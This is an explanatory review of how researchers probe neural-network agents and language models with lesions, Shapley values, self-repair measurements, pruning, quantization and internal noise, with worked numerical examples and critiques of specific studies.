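Testing every combination is rarely possible. Nineteen neurons can be intact or missing in 524,288 combinations, and 51 connections in more than two million billion. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead drew 1,000 random orders for removing the neurons and 1,000 for removing the connections, which gave about 70,000 damaged networks. Each network played 16 games, for a total of more than a million. For the pairs, they could run only 100 orders, and they examined only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold was arbitrary and affected how many paradoxical pairs they found.

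A cheaper approach is to learn a rule from some combinations and use it to predict the others. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, an earlier work from the group that later developed the Shapley method, gave each neuron a contribution cᵢ and predicted the damaged network's performance as

f(c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ),

where mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is not, and f is a curve that never falls as its input rises. They fitted the contributions and the curve together. In a ten-neuron network that they had built to contain redundancy and feedback, single lesions failed to reveal the importance of three redundant neurons. The fitted rule identified them after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and its predictions for a test set of 230 combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the true results. In three evolved agents that searched for food and navigated,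 the correlations were all above 0.99. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* later reported that a method of this kind predicted the effects of multiple lesions in evolved agents significantly better than single lesions did.

However, the rule's form prevents it from describing some kinds of dependence between parts. Suppose two parts balance each other, like motors on opposite sides of a boat, so that losing either one alone does harm but losing both does not. Restoring one part to the doubly damaged network lowers its score, so the rule must give each part a negative contribution. It then predicts that restoring both will leave the score at least as low as restoring one, but the score recovers. The rule may therefore miss this kind of dependence in some networks even if it predicts well in others.

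The Shapley value also doesn't reveal how a part works. Fakhar and Hilgetag discovered the brake by recording the activity of the neurons that the analysis had picked out. A researcher can know that a part matters and still know very little about what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a device that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and removed them one at a time to see whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

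Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any one game. Lesioning transistors in combination would reveal which ones back up or inhibit others, but the only effect measured would still be whether each game starts. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation. For an agent, the equivalent is a task that isolates one ability.

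A Shapley value also leaves out timing, because it is one number for a whole performance. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cellist who plays a brilliant short solo but otherwise plays the same notes as the other cellists. Averaged over the concert, the cellist's value is modest. The researchers developed a version that gives each unit a separate value at every time step, and applied it to a recurrent network that predicted a chaotic signal. One unit whose activity barely fluctuated made a large contribution to the output, which recordings of activity alone would have missed. This version would be harder to interpret in a game, because an intact agent and a damaged one soon face different situations.

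### When other parts seem to take over

In large networks, a lesion often does less damage than the removed part's own output would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it most closely in language models. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total, which the model converts at the end into a score for every possible next word. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers silenced one attention layer, a layer that moves information between words, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer. Self-repair makes it unclear whether to hold the part that does the work in the intact model responsible for the answer, or the parts that make up for its loss.

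Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next word. If no later part responded to the head's removal, the score would fall by that amount. Self-repair is the difference between this expected fall and the actual fall. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Removing a helpful head sometimes even raised the score.

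Part of this effect comes from rescaling. Before these models compute the final scores, they divide the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Without rescaling, removing the head leaves 9.5. If the remaining total is scaled up by 2%, the score becomes 9.69, which recovers more than a third of the loss even though no other part behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

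The amount of rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output, so the apparent repair is partly a product of the lesion method. Rushing and Nanda examined the words on which one head had the largest direct effect. The rescaling worked in the direction of repair on 91% of those words when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

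### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some parts constantly oppose the part that is later removed. On their account, the lesion only releases that opposition, and no part takes over afterward.

Their task asks a language model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each of four models, Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's ability to tell the two apart. Rather than only deleting a core neuron, they set it to a range of values and described each value by how much of the true-or-false signal remained. If the neuron's activation is x on the statement and x′ on its partner, setting it to v gives the level

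λ = (2v − x − x′) / (x − x′).

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues call λ the dose, although the undamaged network is at λ = 1, not 0.

The formula shows how unpredictable an ordinary lesion can be. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the neuron would normally send. If the two activations are 6 and 5.6, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −29. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a λ close to 0 overall, but it can be far off for individual pairs. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, values taken from an alternative problem did much more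 harm than averages did, as we would expect if the former were near λ = −1 and the averages near 0.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the correct answer at each level. If a part switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead they found roughly straight lines,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes when the core is neutral and γ is how strongly it depends on the core's signal. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights. In one model, a counterweight that lowered the correct answer's margin by 2.1 in normal operation raised it by 3.9 once the core's signal had been pushed far enough the other way. The slopes also tended to be steeper where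 the weights connected a part more closely to the core, which suggests that the coupling exists before any lesion.

The evidence for straight lines is good but limited. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the results at two intermediate levels fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation in the four models. Ahmad and colleagues point out that other smooth curves might have predicted them equally well. They tested one true-or-false task and chose parts whose outputs were obviously connected to words for truth or falsehood. They also tested the standard example of self-repair, a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 that identifies which person a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test there followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in the four larger models, far less than Rushing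 and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink the running total the way deleting a head usually does.

The replacement value therefore affects how much repair a researcher sees, and can even determine whether a part appears to help or hinder. The coupling is a property of the trained weights, but it may or may not protect the agent, as the illustrative comparison below shows. In both columns, the main part contributes 10 to the score, and a lesion sets its signal to neutral.

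| Condition | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts intact | 10 | 6 |
| Main part lost | 4 | 0 |
| Second part lost | 10 | 10 |
| Both parts lost | 0 | 0 |

Removing the main part lowers the score by 6 points in both networks. Because its direct effect was 10, a researcher would record the same self-repair of 4 in each. Yet the network with the backup still scores 4, while the one with the counterweight scores 0. Both second parts fit the straight-line rule with a slope of −4, but "own" is 4 for the backup and 0 for the counterweight. A straight line is therefore compatible with a real backup, and survival depends on whether the second part still helps when the main signal is absent.

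*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single units in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Its method removes a main set of parts, then ranks the others by how much more harm their removal does than before. It recovered the known backups in the GPT-2 circuit and also worked on eight other models. In the table, removing the backup has no effect on the score while the main part is present, but lowers it by 4 points once the main part is gone. Removing the counterweight raises the score by 4 points while the main part is present and has no effect afterwards. The harm from removal increases by 4 points in both cases, so a researcher also needs to look at the remaining score to tell the two apart.

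### What does surviving every single lesion imply?

Networks with a workspace are a useful test because one part is wired differently from the others. In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) built networks from small recurrent subnetworks and trained only the input weights, the output weights and the connections between subnetworks. In the workspace design, one central subnetwork exchanged signals with all the others, which had no direct connections to one another. The networks classified small images received one pixel at a time, so they were not agents acting in an environment.

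A workspace network with 24 subnetworks classified 62.6% of the images correctly. Ennis and colleagues removed each subnetwork in turn after training, and accuracy stayed above 50% in more than half of these tests. Workspace networks generally tolerated such removals better than networks of the same size with other wiring, including a randomly connected one that was more accurate when intact (68.9%). But removing the central subnetwork ruined the performance of every workspace network, so it would be false to claim that these networks can withstand the loss of any single subnetwork.

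Overall accuracy also hid some failures. When intact, the randomly connected network recognised frogs and horses about equally well. Removing almost any subnetwork badly damaged its recognition of frogs, but its recognition of horses survived most removals. Ennis and colleagues never removed two subnetworks together, so their results don't show whether the outer subnetworks of the workspace design could replace one another or whether each had a small function of its own.

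The number of parts removed is a poor guide to the damage. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its 256 specialised subnetworks, or "experts". They used estimated Shapley values to rank the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then removed them in groups and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The intact model solved about 65% of these. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

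Training can change how many neurons a network depends on. Dixit and colleagues also trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some of them with a penalty on large weights. In the penalised networks, removing the 160 least important neurons made no difference, but removing the 40 most important reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%.

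If an agent survives every single lesion, it has no single point of failure among the parts tested, on the tasks tested and with the replacement value used. Predicting what happens when pairs are removed takes a further assumption. If two parts are spares for each other, the agent survives losing either one but fails completely when it loses both. A network of 51 connections has 51 single lesions but 1,275 possible pairs and 20,825 possible triples. If losses added up, the single results would predict all of these, and removing ten parts that each lower the score by 2 points would lower it by 20. Spares and brakes are the cases in which losses don't add up. An agent can also survive a large lesion but not a smaller one inside it, as the brake in the Space Invaders agent shows.

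Single lesions are most useful when faults are rare and independent. If each of 51 connections has a 0.1% chance of failing, there is about a 5% chance that at least one fails, and in 97.5% of those cases only one does. An agent that survives every single lesion would survive nearly all the faults it is likely to meet. But connections that share a chip or a power supply can fail together, and an attacker can choose which ones to disable. Testing for these failures requires removing the groups of parts that could fail at the same time.

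## What does reducing an agent's capacity show?

Reducing capacity shrinks a part of an agent instead of removing it, so a researcher can do it in steps and measure performance at each one. Engineers run similar experiments to find out how far they can shrink an agent before it fails, because a smaller network needs less memory and energy.

### Ways to shrink a network

A memory made of separate slots is the easiest part to shrink. The researcher masks some of the slots so that the agent cannot write to or read from them. Narrowing a layer works in much the same way. For example, silencing 128 of its 256 units halves its width. As with any lesion, the researcher has to choose which units to silence and what value to put in their place.

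Pruning sets individual weights to zero. According to *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues, 2024), engineers most often remove the weights closest to zero. They may remove the smallest weights across the whole network, remove the same share from every layer, or spare the small input and output layers, which tolerate pruning poorly.

Quantization lowers numerical precision. A network commonly stores each weight and activation as a 32-bit number, and quantization rounds it to one of the 2ᵇ levels that b bits can represent. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, replace a weight x with

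(s/q) × clip(round(qx/s)), where q = 2ᵇ⁻¹.

Here s sets the range of values, and "clip" replaces any whole number below −q with −q and any above q − 1 with q − 1. With s = 1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.297 at 8 bits, 0.25 at 3 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits. Engineers can quantize a network after training it (post-training quantization) or apply the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training).

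The damage from reducing capacity depends on where the reduction falls as well as how large it is, so reporting only its size can be misleading. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compared several ways of choosing which layers of an image classifier to run at low precision, all within the same overall budget. One version of the network scored 87.1% under one choice, 82.5% under a random choice and 63.7% under the most harmful choice. Two other versions scored about 88% under all three.

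### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots performance against the amount of capacity removed. A gradual decline suggests that most of the capacity contributed to performance. A flat stretch followed by a sharp drop, or threshold, suggests that the agent didn't need the capacity removed before the drop. In a collapse, performance falls to the level of an agent with no relevant information.

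Three doses are too few to show whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly between two of them. Averaging can also change the shape of the curve. If ten copies of an agent each fail suddenly, but at ten different doses, their average performance declines gradually.

The measured drop in performance also depends on the score, because a score that requires remembering two cues falls faster than the agent's memory for either one. An agent that remembers each cue 90% of the time, independently, gets both right in 81% of episodes. If it remembers each cue 50% of the time, it gets both right in 25%.

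Kresse and Lampert trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot, and with one of their two learning methods, reducing capacity by lowering precision appeared to improve the return.

### Four slots, two slots and none

Phua trained B1, which has a workspace but no self-model, with four slots on the two-cue dual task, then tested it with four, two or no slots. At each capacity, each of the 20 copies played 32 episodes, for a total of 640.

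| Slots available | Episodes with both cues reported correctly | Correct actions, over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 44.8% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 12.7% |

Most copies in the middle row must have succeeded in very roughly a quarter of their episodes. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, whereas a mixture of perfect and useless copies would have had one of about 45. Playing only 32 episodes each would by itself produce a spread of about 8 points. The overall shape of the curve remains unknown, because an agent with three slots might do as well as one with four or as badly as one with two.

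Phua also reports a "report-window" accuracy of 89.2%, 19.6% and 14.1% at the three capacities, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above. This cannot be the accuracy of the two reports alone, because an agent that gets both right in 28.1% of episodes must get at least 28.1% of its reports right. The measure may include other steps near the reports.

Phua also gives two effect sizes for the comparison between four slots and two, 9.70 in the results section and 1.65 in the discussion. An effect size of this kind is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among copies. The value of 9.70 agrees with the averages and spreads that Phua reports for the two-cue score. The value of 1.65 fits none of the three accuracy measures, so it is probably a mistake. An effect size does not explain why the score fell.

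### A cue the agent holds but cannot use

Phua also looked for the stimulus inside the agents with a decoder, a separate model trained to read a fact from an agent's internal state. The decoder had to identify which of two stimuli the agent had received, using its internal state at steps where the agent could not report the stimulus. Phua ran the decoder on 5 copies at each capacity from zero to four slots.

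Phua scored the decoder by its area under the ROC curve minus the area it achieved with shuffled labels. The score was about 0.51 at every capacity from one to four slots, and −0.12 with no slots. Phua attributes scores below zero to chance variation in small samples.

The decoder scored about 0.5, the most this measure allows, so it made almost no errors and had no room to improve as the number of slots grew. One slot is also enough to hold a label with two possible values, whereas the dual task requires two cues. The flat curve therefore does not show that both cues survived at two slots.

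A cue that survives the damage may still fail to guide the agent's action. A researcher can fit a new decoder to the damaged state, but the agent's readout keeps the weights it learned from the intact state. Suppose the slot that holds the colour adds 1 to a sum for red and subtracts 1 for blue, while the other slots always add 3. The readout learns to answer "red" when the sum is above 3. If a researcher masks the other slots, the sum is either 1 or −1, and the agent always answers "blue". A decoder fitted to the new sums would put its threshold at 0 and identify the colour correctly every time.

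### What the wiring decided in advance

The cues in this task pass only through the workspace, so an agent with no slots was bound to fail, as was a decoder applied to the rest of the agent's state. For the same reason, A0 and A1 chose the correct action on only 16.1% and 15.2% of steps. Phua reports that B1 outperformed them by a large, statistically significant margin, but this confirms only that the cues could not reach the agent's actions any other way.

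The exact zero needs further explanation. An agent that guessed independently among the seven actions at each report would get both right in 1 episode out of 49, or about 2%. It would succeed in about 13 of 640 episodes, and the probability of no successes would be about two in a million.

Without slots, the agents were probably repeating one action. B1's readout receives only the contents of the slots, so with none its input never changes and it should favour the same action at every step. This fits the result that 12.7% of actions were correct, close to the one in seven expected from chance. If the two reports require different actions, as Phua's description of the training suggests, one repeated action cannot be right for both.

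The result at two slots is more informative and harder to interpret. Two slots should be enough for two cues, and Phua notes that the four-slot workspace rarely fills up during these short episodes. But the agents may also write other things there, and Phua's measurements indicate that the signal to report leaves its own trace in the slots. When both slots are full, the next entry overwrites the first slot, which may hold one of the cues.

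Phua showed that such overwriting happens when distracting stimuli follow a cue. The trace of the cue started at about the same strength with two slots as with four. With four slots, it lasted through four distractors, but with two, it was gone by the second distractor. The writing rule predicts this loss because, with two slots, the cue occupies one, the first distractor fills the other, and the second distractor replaces the cue.

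Lack of room may be only part of the explanation. The readout learned to use four slots, so with two it loses half of its input. It would have received empty slots early in its training episodes, but perhaps never when a report was due. Accuracy over all steps fell by 46 points, although only about 3% of steps require a report, so most of the new errors must have occurred while the agent was moving around and did not need to remember either cue. This suggests that the missing input disrupted the readout more generally. But the information the agent needed for moving also passes through the slots, so overwriting could have caused some of these errors too.

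Retraining the readout would separate the two explanations. The researcher would mask two slots, freeze the rest of the agent and let only the readout learn again. If J₄ and J₂ are the original scores with four and two slots, and J₂* is the score with two slots after retraining, the loss splits into two parts:

J₄ − J₂ = (J₄ − J₂*) + (J₂* − J₂).

The loss that remains after the readout is retrained measures the lack of capacity, while the loss that retraining recovers comes from unfamiliar input. If retraining raised the score from 28.1% to 80%, for example, lack of capacity would account for 19.5 of the 71.4 points lost, and unfamiliar input for the other 51.9.

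### Agents that learn to manage with less

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control*, made this kind of comparison with a policy that drives a simulated car from camera images. They retrained the whole network, not only its readout. In familiar towns and weather, the full-precision policy completed 82% of its drives. Rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits after training cut this to 34%. Further training at 4 bits raised it to 62%, and a version of that training that gave extra weight to critical moments raised it to 80%. A 4-bit network can therefore do the task nearly as well, and at least 46 of the 48 percentage points lost to rounding came from weights that did not suit the lower precision.

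In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) trained agents with many different memory sizes, each set from the start, to navigate realistic three-dimensional spaces with the help of sound. At small memory sizes, agents with a workspace performed better and more consistently than agents with a standard recurrent memory. The difference disappeared at larger sizes, and larger workspaces brought no significant improvement. Agents with small workspaces also combined sight and sound more over time, so training with a small workspace seems to have changed how the agents used it.

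As with lesions made before training, such an experiment shows how much memory an agent needs to learn the task. It doesn't show how well a trained agent would perform if someone masked most of its memory.

The same distinction appears in recent work on small control policies. Kresse and Lampert trained policies at low precision to control five simulated robots, with 10 copies per setting. They looked for the smallest policy that "matched" full precision, meaning its average return was no more than one standard deviation below the full-precision average. They first reduced the precision of the weights and internal activations, then the width of the layers, and finally the precision of the input. The full-precision policies had 256 units per hidden layer. The last column, calculated from their reported returns, shows how far the average could fall and still count as a match.

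| Simulated robot | Units per hidden layer | Bits, weights and internal activations | Bits, input | Largest fall that counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 8% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 128 | 2 | 3 | 8% |
| Ant (four legs) | 64 | 2 | 3 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 16 | 2 | 6 | 26% |

The input usually needed more precision than the rest of the network. Kresse and Lampert suggest that coarse rounding at the input makes similar sensor readings indistinguishable, so later layers cannot recover the difference. After the first layer, the information is spread over many units, so rounding any one of them matters less.

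These policies had adapted to low precision during training. For comparison, Kresse and Lampert cite an earlier experiment in which other researchers quantized controllers for a real inverted pendulum after training. The controllers kept most of their performance at 4 bits but performed substantially worse at 3 bits and below.

The small policies also tolerated random noise in their observations at least as well as the full-precision ones. One explanation Kresse and Lampert offer is that rounding removes many small disturbances, and training teaches the policy to act stably when an observation moves to a neighbouring level. But most of the small policies also had fewer units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of precision.

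Pruning during training can be just as drastic. Ivanov and colleagues trained each network normally for the first fifth of its training, removed weights gradually until four-fifths of the way through, and then let the remaining weights adjust. If p is the share of the pruning period that has passed and s_f is the final share of weights to remove, the share removed so far is

s_f × (1 − (1 − p)³).

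When the target is to remove 98% of the weights, about 86% are gone halfway through the pruning period. Pruning then slows, which gives the network time to adapt. On most of the simulated robots, networks with two hidden layers of 256 units lost 98% of their weights with no drop in return, but on HalfCheetah the limit was 80%.

These percentages depend on more than the task. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, pruned networks of the same size during training, but used a different learning method and also tested them against an attacker that slightly altered each observation. Their Hopper agents got worse at the ordinary task beyond about 40% pruning, and their Walker2d agents lost their robustness beyond about 50%. HalfCheetah tolerated the most pruning, about 70%, although it had tolerated the least in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments.

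### What a guarantee about pruning covers

Despite the title of their work, Pedley and colleagues do not prove that pruning is harmless. Their theorem concerns the return that an agent can lose to an attacker, and has the form

loss under attack ≤ k × L × ε,

where ε is the largest change the attacker can make to an observation and k depends on the rewards and the type of policy. L is an upper limit on how strongly the network's output can respond to its input, and comes from multiplying together measures of the size of each layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can only reduce L or leave it unchanged, so pruning never makes the guarantee weaker.

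The actual loss can grow while the limit on it shrinks. For example, if two hidden units each pass on the same input x, and the output is 5 times the first unit minus 5 times the second, the output is always zero and an attacker cannot affect it. Pruning the second connection makes the output 5x, which an attacker can change easily, even though L falls from 10 to about 7.1. The brake in the Space Invaders agent was so important because of the same kind of cancellation.

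At the other extreme, removing every weight makes L zero and the guarantee perfect, but the agent then ignores its observations, like the Freeway agents that always moved up. The theorem limits only the gap between ordinary performance and performance under attack, so it would also hold for an agent that did badly in both. Pedley and colleagues address this with a separate result that adds a term for any ordinary performance lost through pruning.

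### Losses that an average can hide

An agent's average return can stay high even if it loses an ability it rarely needs. Suppose one episode in twenty requires recovering from a stumble, and a shrunken agent can no longer do this. If all episodes are worth the same, the average return falls by at most 5%. Kresse and Lampert would count a drop of that size as a match on all five of their tasks. Their results, like those of Ivanov and colleagues, are averages over whole episodes, so they cannot rule out such a loss.

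More direct evidence comes from policies that learned by imitation. Park and colleagues compared the actions of a robot-arm policy at full precision and at 4 bits, step by step. The actions hardly differed at most steps, but they differed greatly at a few critical ones, such as when the arm gripped or released an object, and these large differences led to failures. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the network usually limits the growth of rounding errors but fails to do so at rare positions.

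A few wrong actions can make an agent fail a whole episode. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, and a shrunken agent has an independent 20% chance of error at each of two critical steps, where either error causes failure. If it chooses correctly on all other steps, it errs on an average of only 0.2% of steps but fails in 36% of episodes. The average difference between the actions of the original and shrunken agents is therefore a poor measure of how much the reduction hurts performance.

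The choice of test conditions can also hide losses in performance. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) reports that quantized robot policies performed well under standard conditions, but that quantization consistently lowered their success rate when the surroundings changed.

Averages over separately trained copies have the same weakness. Pedley and colleagues trained five copies for each setting and reported how the worst one performed under attack. On Walker2d, one method that removed about 30% of the weights raised the average return under attack by 13%, but the worst copy achieved only 68% of the unpruned baseline. Across three tasks and four pruning methods, the worst copy fell below the unpruned baseline in 7 of the 12 combinations, in one case to 22% of it. They had picked the pruning level with the best average, which is little help to someone who trains a single agent and gets a poor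 one.

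## What does tolerance of noise in the internal state measure?

Unlike lesions and capacity reductions, which take something away from an agent, latent noise leaves every part in place and makes the numbers passed between them less accurate. A researcher can increase the noise in very small steps to find the level at which the agent starts to fail. That level is easy to compare between agents, but it depends on several things besides their robustness.

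### Raising the noise until the agent fails

Phua ran this test on the two-cue dual task. B1 and B2 hold the cues in a workspace of 64 numbers. After the agent wrote to the workspace and before the rest of the network read from it, Phua added to each number a separate random value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Phua ran 50 episodes at each noise level and measured how often the agent chose the right action at the steps that call for a report.

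L75 is the value of σ at which this accuracy falls to 75%. An experiment tests only certain noise levels, so L75 usually lies between two of them. If an agent scores 80% at σ = 0.03 and 70% at σ = 0.05, a straight line between the two points gives an L75 of 0.04.

B1's reports were always right without noise, and its L75 was about 0.04. The numbers in the workspace normally vary with a standard deviation of 1, so noise about 4% as large as their usual variation made a quarter of the reports wrong. By σ = 0.10, accuracy had fallen to near chance, about 14%.

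Phua tried two common remedies on B1. One combined dropout, which silences random units during training, with a penalty on large weights. The other added noise to the workspace during training. Neither helped. L75 was 0.033 with the first and 0.035 with the second. Phua does not report how strong the training noise was. If it was well below 0.04, the network could already tolerate it, so training with it would have changed the network little.

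B2, which also has a self-model, was still right more than 80% of the time at σ = 0.50, the highest level tested. Its L75 is therefore more than twelve times B1's. B2 remained robust when Phua switched off the self-model and fed the workspace directly into the action readout.

Phua's description doesn't make clear whether the noise stays in the slots from one step to the next, which affects how to read these doses. If the noise stays, the random values add up, and after t steps the error in a stored number has a standard deviation of σ√t. A cue held for 16 steps would then carry four times the stated noise.

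### What L75 measures in a simple readout

L75 is easiest to understand in an agent that uses a linear readout to choose between two answers, say red and blue. The readout multiplies each number in the internal state z by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers "red" if the score w·z + b is above zero. The margin m of a correct decision is the distance between the score and zero.

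Noise in the state adds a weighted sum of random values to the score. Such a sum also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The answer stays correct unless the noise pushes the score past zero, so

accuracy = Φ(m / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. Since Φ(0.674) = 0.75, accuracy reaches 75% when m/(σ‖w‖) = 0.674, which gives

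L75 = m / (0.674‖w‖).

The ratio m/‖w‖ is the shortest distance from the state to the decision boundary, the set of states at which the score is zero. L75 is therefore about 1.5 times this distance. For example, if the weights are 3 and 4 and the margin is 1, then ‖w‖ = 5, the distance is 0.2 and L75 is about 0.30.

If B1 had such a readout, an L75 of 0.04 would put its states about 0.027 from the boundary. A state made of 64 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, typically lies about √64 = 8 from the average state, so the distance to the boundary would be only about 0.3% of that. For B2, an accuracy above 80% at σ = 0.50 would imply a distance of more than 0.42, at least 15 times B1's.

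These distances are rough guides, because the real agents have seven actions and a nonlinear readout (a small network with several layers). The formula also seems to leave something out. Suppose seven actions have scores with independent noise, and the six wrong actions trail the right one by the same margin. An agent that is right 75% of the time at σ = 0.04 should still be right roughly 35% of the time at σ = 0.10, but B1 was near chance at that noise level. The nonlinear readout may explain the faster decline, or noise may have built up in the slots.

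The formula also describes a single decision, but L75 comes from an average over many decisions. Suppose an agent's state lies 0.1 from the boundary when the cue is red and 0.01 from it when the cue is blue. If both cues are equally common, its L75 is about 0.065. At that noise level it reports red correctly 94% of the time and blue only 56% of the time.

### Same behaviour, different L75

Multiplying every number in an agent's workspace by 10 and dividing the readout's weights by 10 leaves every score the same, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But ‖w‖ falls to a tenth of its old value while m is unchanged, so L75 rises from 0.04 to 0.4.

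Phua avoids this problem by stating the noise relative to the normal variation of the workspace. However, two agents can still hold the same information in different ways, even if all their numbers vary equally. Consider two agents that each store two numbers:

| | First number | Second number | L75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | u + δ | u − δ | 0.063 |
| Agent 2 | u | +1 for red, −1 for blue | 1.48 |

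Here u is unrelated information with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is +0.03 for red and −0.03 for blue. All four numbers have a standard deviation of about 1. Agent 1 finds the colour by subtracting its second number from its first, while Agent 2 reads it from the second number alone. Both always give the right answer without noise, but their L75 values differ by a factor of more than 20.

Lee (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, describes a similar problem in correcting the internal states of robot policies. Changing the relative scales of the coordinates can change the correction the method applies, even if a statistical description of the states remains equally accurate.

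The source of the noise determines whether this dependence on scale is a flaw. If a chip adds errors of a fixed size to every stored number, Agent 2 is safer, and multiplying all the activations by 10 does protect an agent. If the errors grow in proportion to the numbers, as they do when a computer rounds to a fixed number of significant digits, the multiplication gives no protection.

### Random noise and the worst possible push

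Noise at B1's L75 moves the internal state much further than the distance to the boundary. *LoRN* (2026), which is about steering robot policies, notes that a list of N independent standard normal values has a length close to √N. For 64 numbers and σ = 0.04, the noise is therefore about 0.32 long, and its length varies by only about 9% between draws.

In the linear example, a push of 0.027 straight towards the boundary reaches it, and a slightly longer one always changes the answer. Random noise about twelve times as long changes the answer only a quarter of the time, because the noise spreads over 64 directions and this decision depends on only one of them. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04.

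The gap widens as the state grows. With 6,400 numbers and the same distance to the boundary, L75 would still be 0.04, but noise at that level would have a length of 3.2, about 120 times the shortest push that reaches the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same scaling for Gaussian noise when the weights point in a random direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries, with bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary curves, and to noise that affects only some directions, for which the tolerance lies between the random and the worst case.

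L75 therefore does not measure how well an agent, including B2, would withstand an opponent who can choose the push. If B2's readout were linear and its accuracy at σ = 0.50 were exactly 80%, it would survive most random noise of length 4, but a chosen push of length about 0.42 would bring it to the boundary.

Disturbances that no opponent chose can also favour some directions. Lee studied this in trained policies for simulated robot arms, with frozen weights. Noise in the observations shifted an internal state of 512 numbers, and Lee split each shift into two parts. One part covered the coordinates in which the state varies most when the policy processes expert demonstrations (29 in a task called Square and 11 in a task called Can). The other part covered the rest. Lee then added each part separately to a clean state. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

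| Task | When Lee added the disturbance | High-variation coordinates | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | First step only | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| Square | Every step | 47.7 | 74.7 |
| Can | First step only | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Can | Every step | 59.3 | 89.3 |

Without any disturbance, the policies succeeded in 79.0% of episodes on Square and 90.7% on Can, so disturbing a few coordinates at every step caused most of the drop in success. Gaussian noise of equal strength in 512 independent directions would put only about 6% of its variance into any 29 of them, so it would mostly test directions that matter less. However, Lee kept each part of the shift at its original size, so a difference in size may explain some of the contrast.

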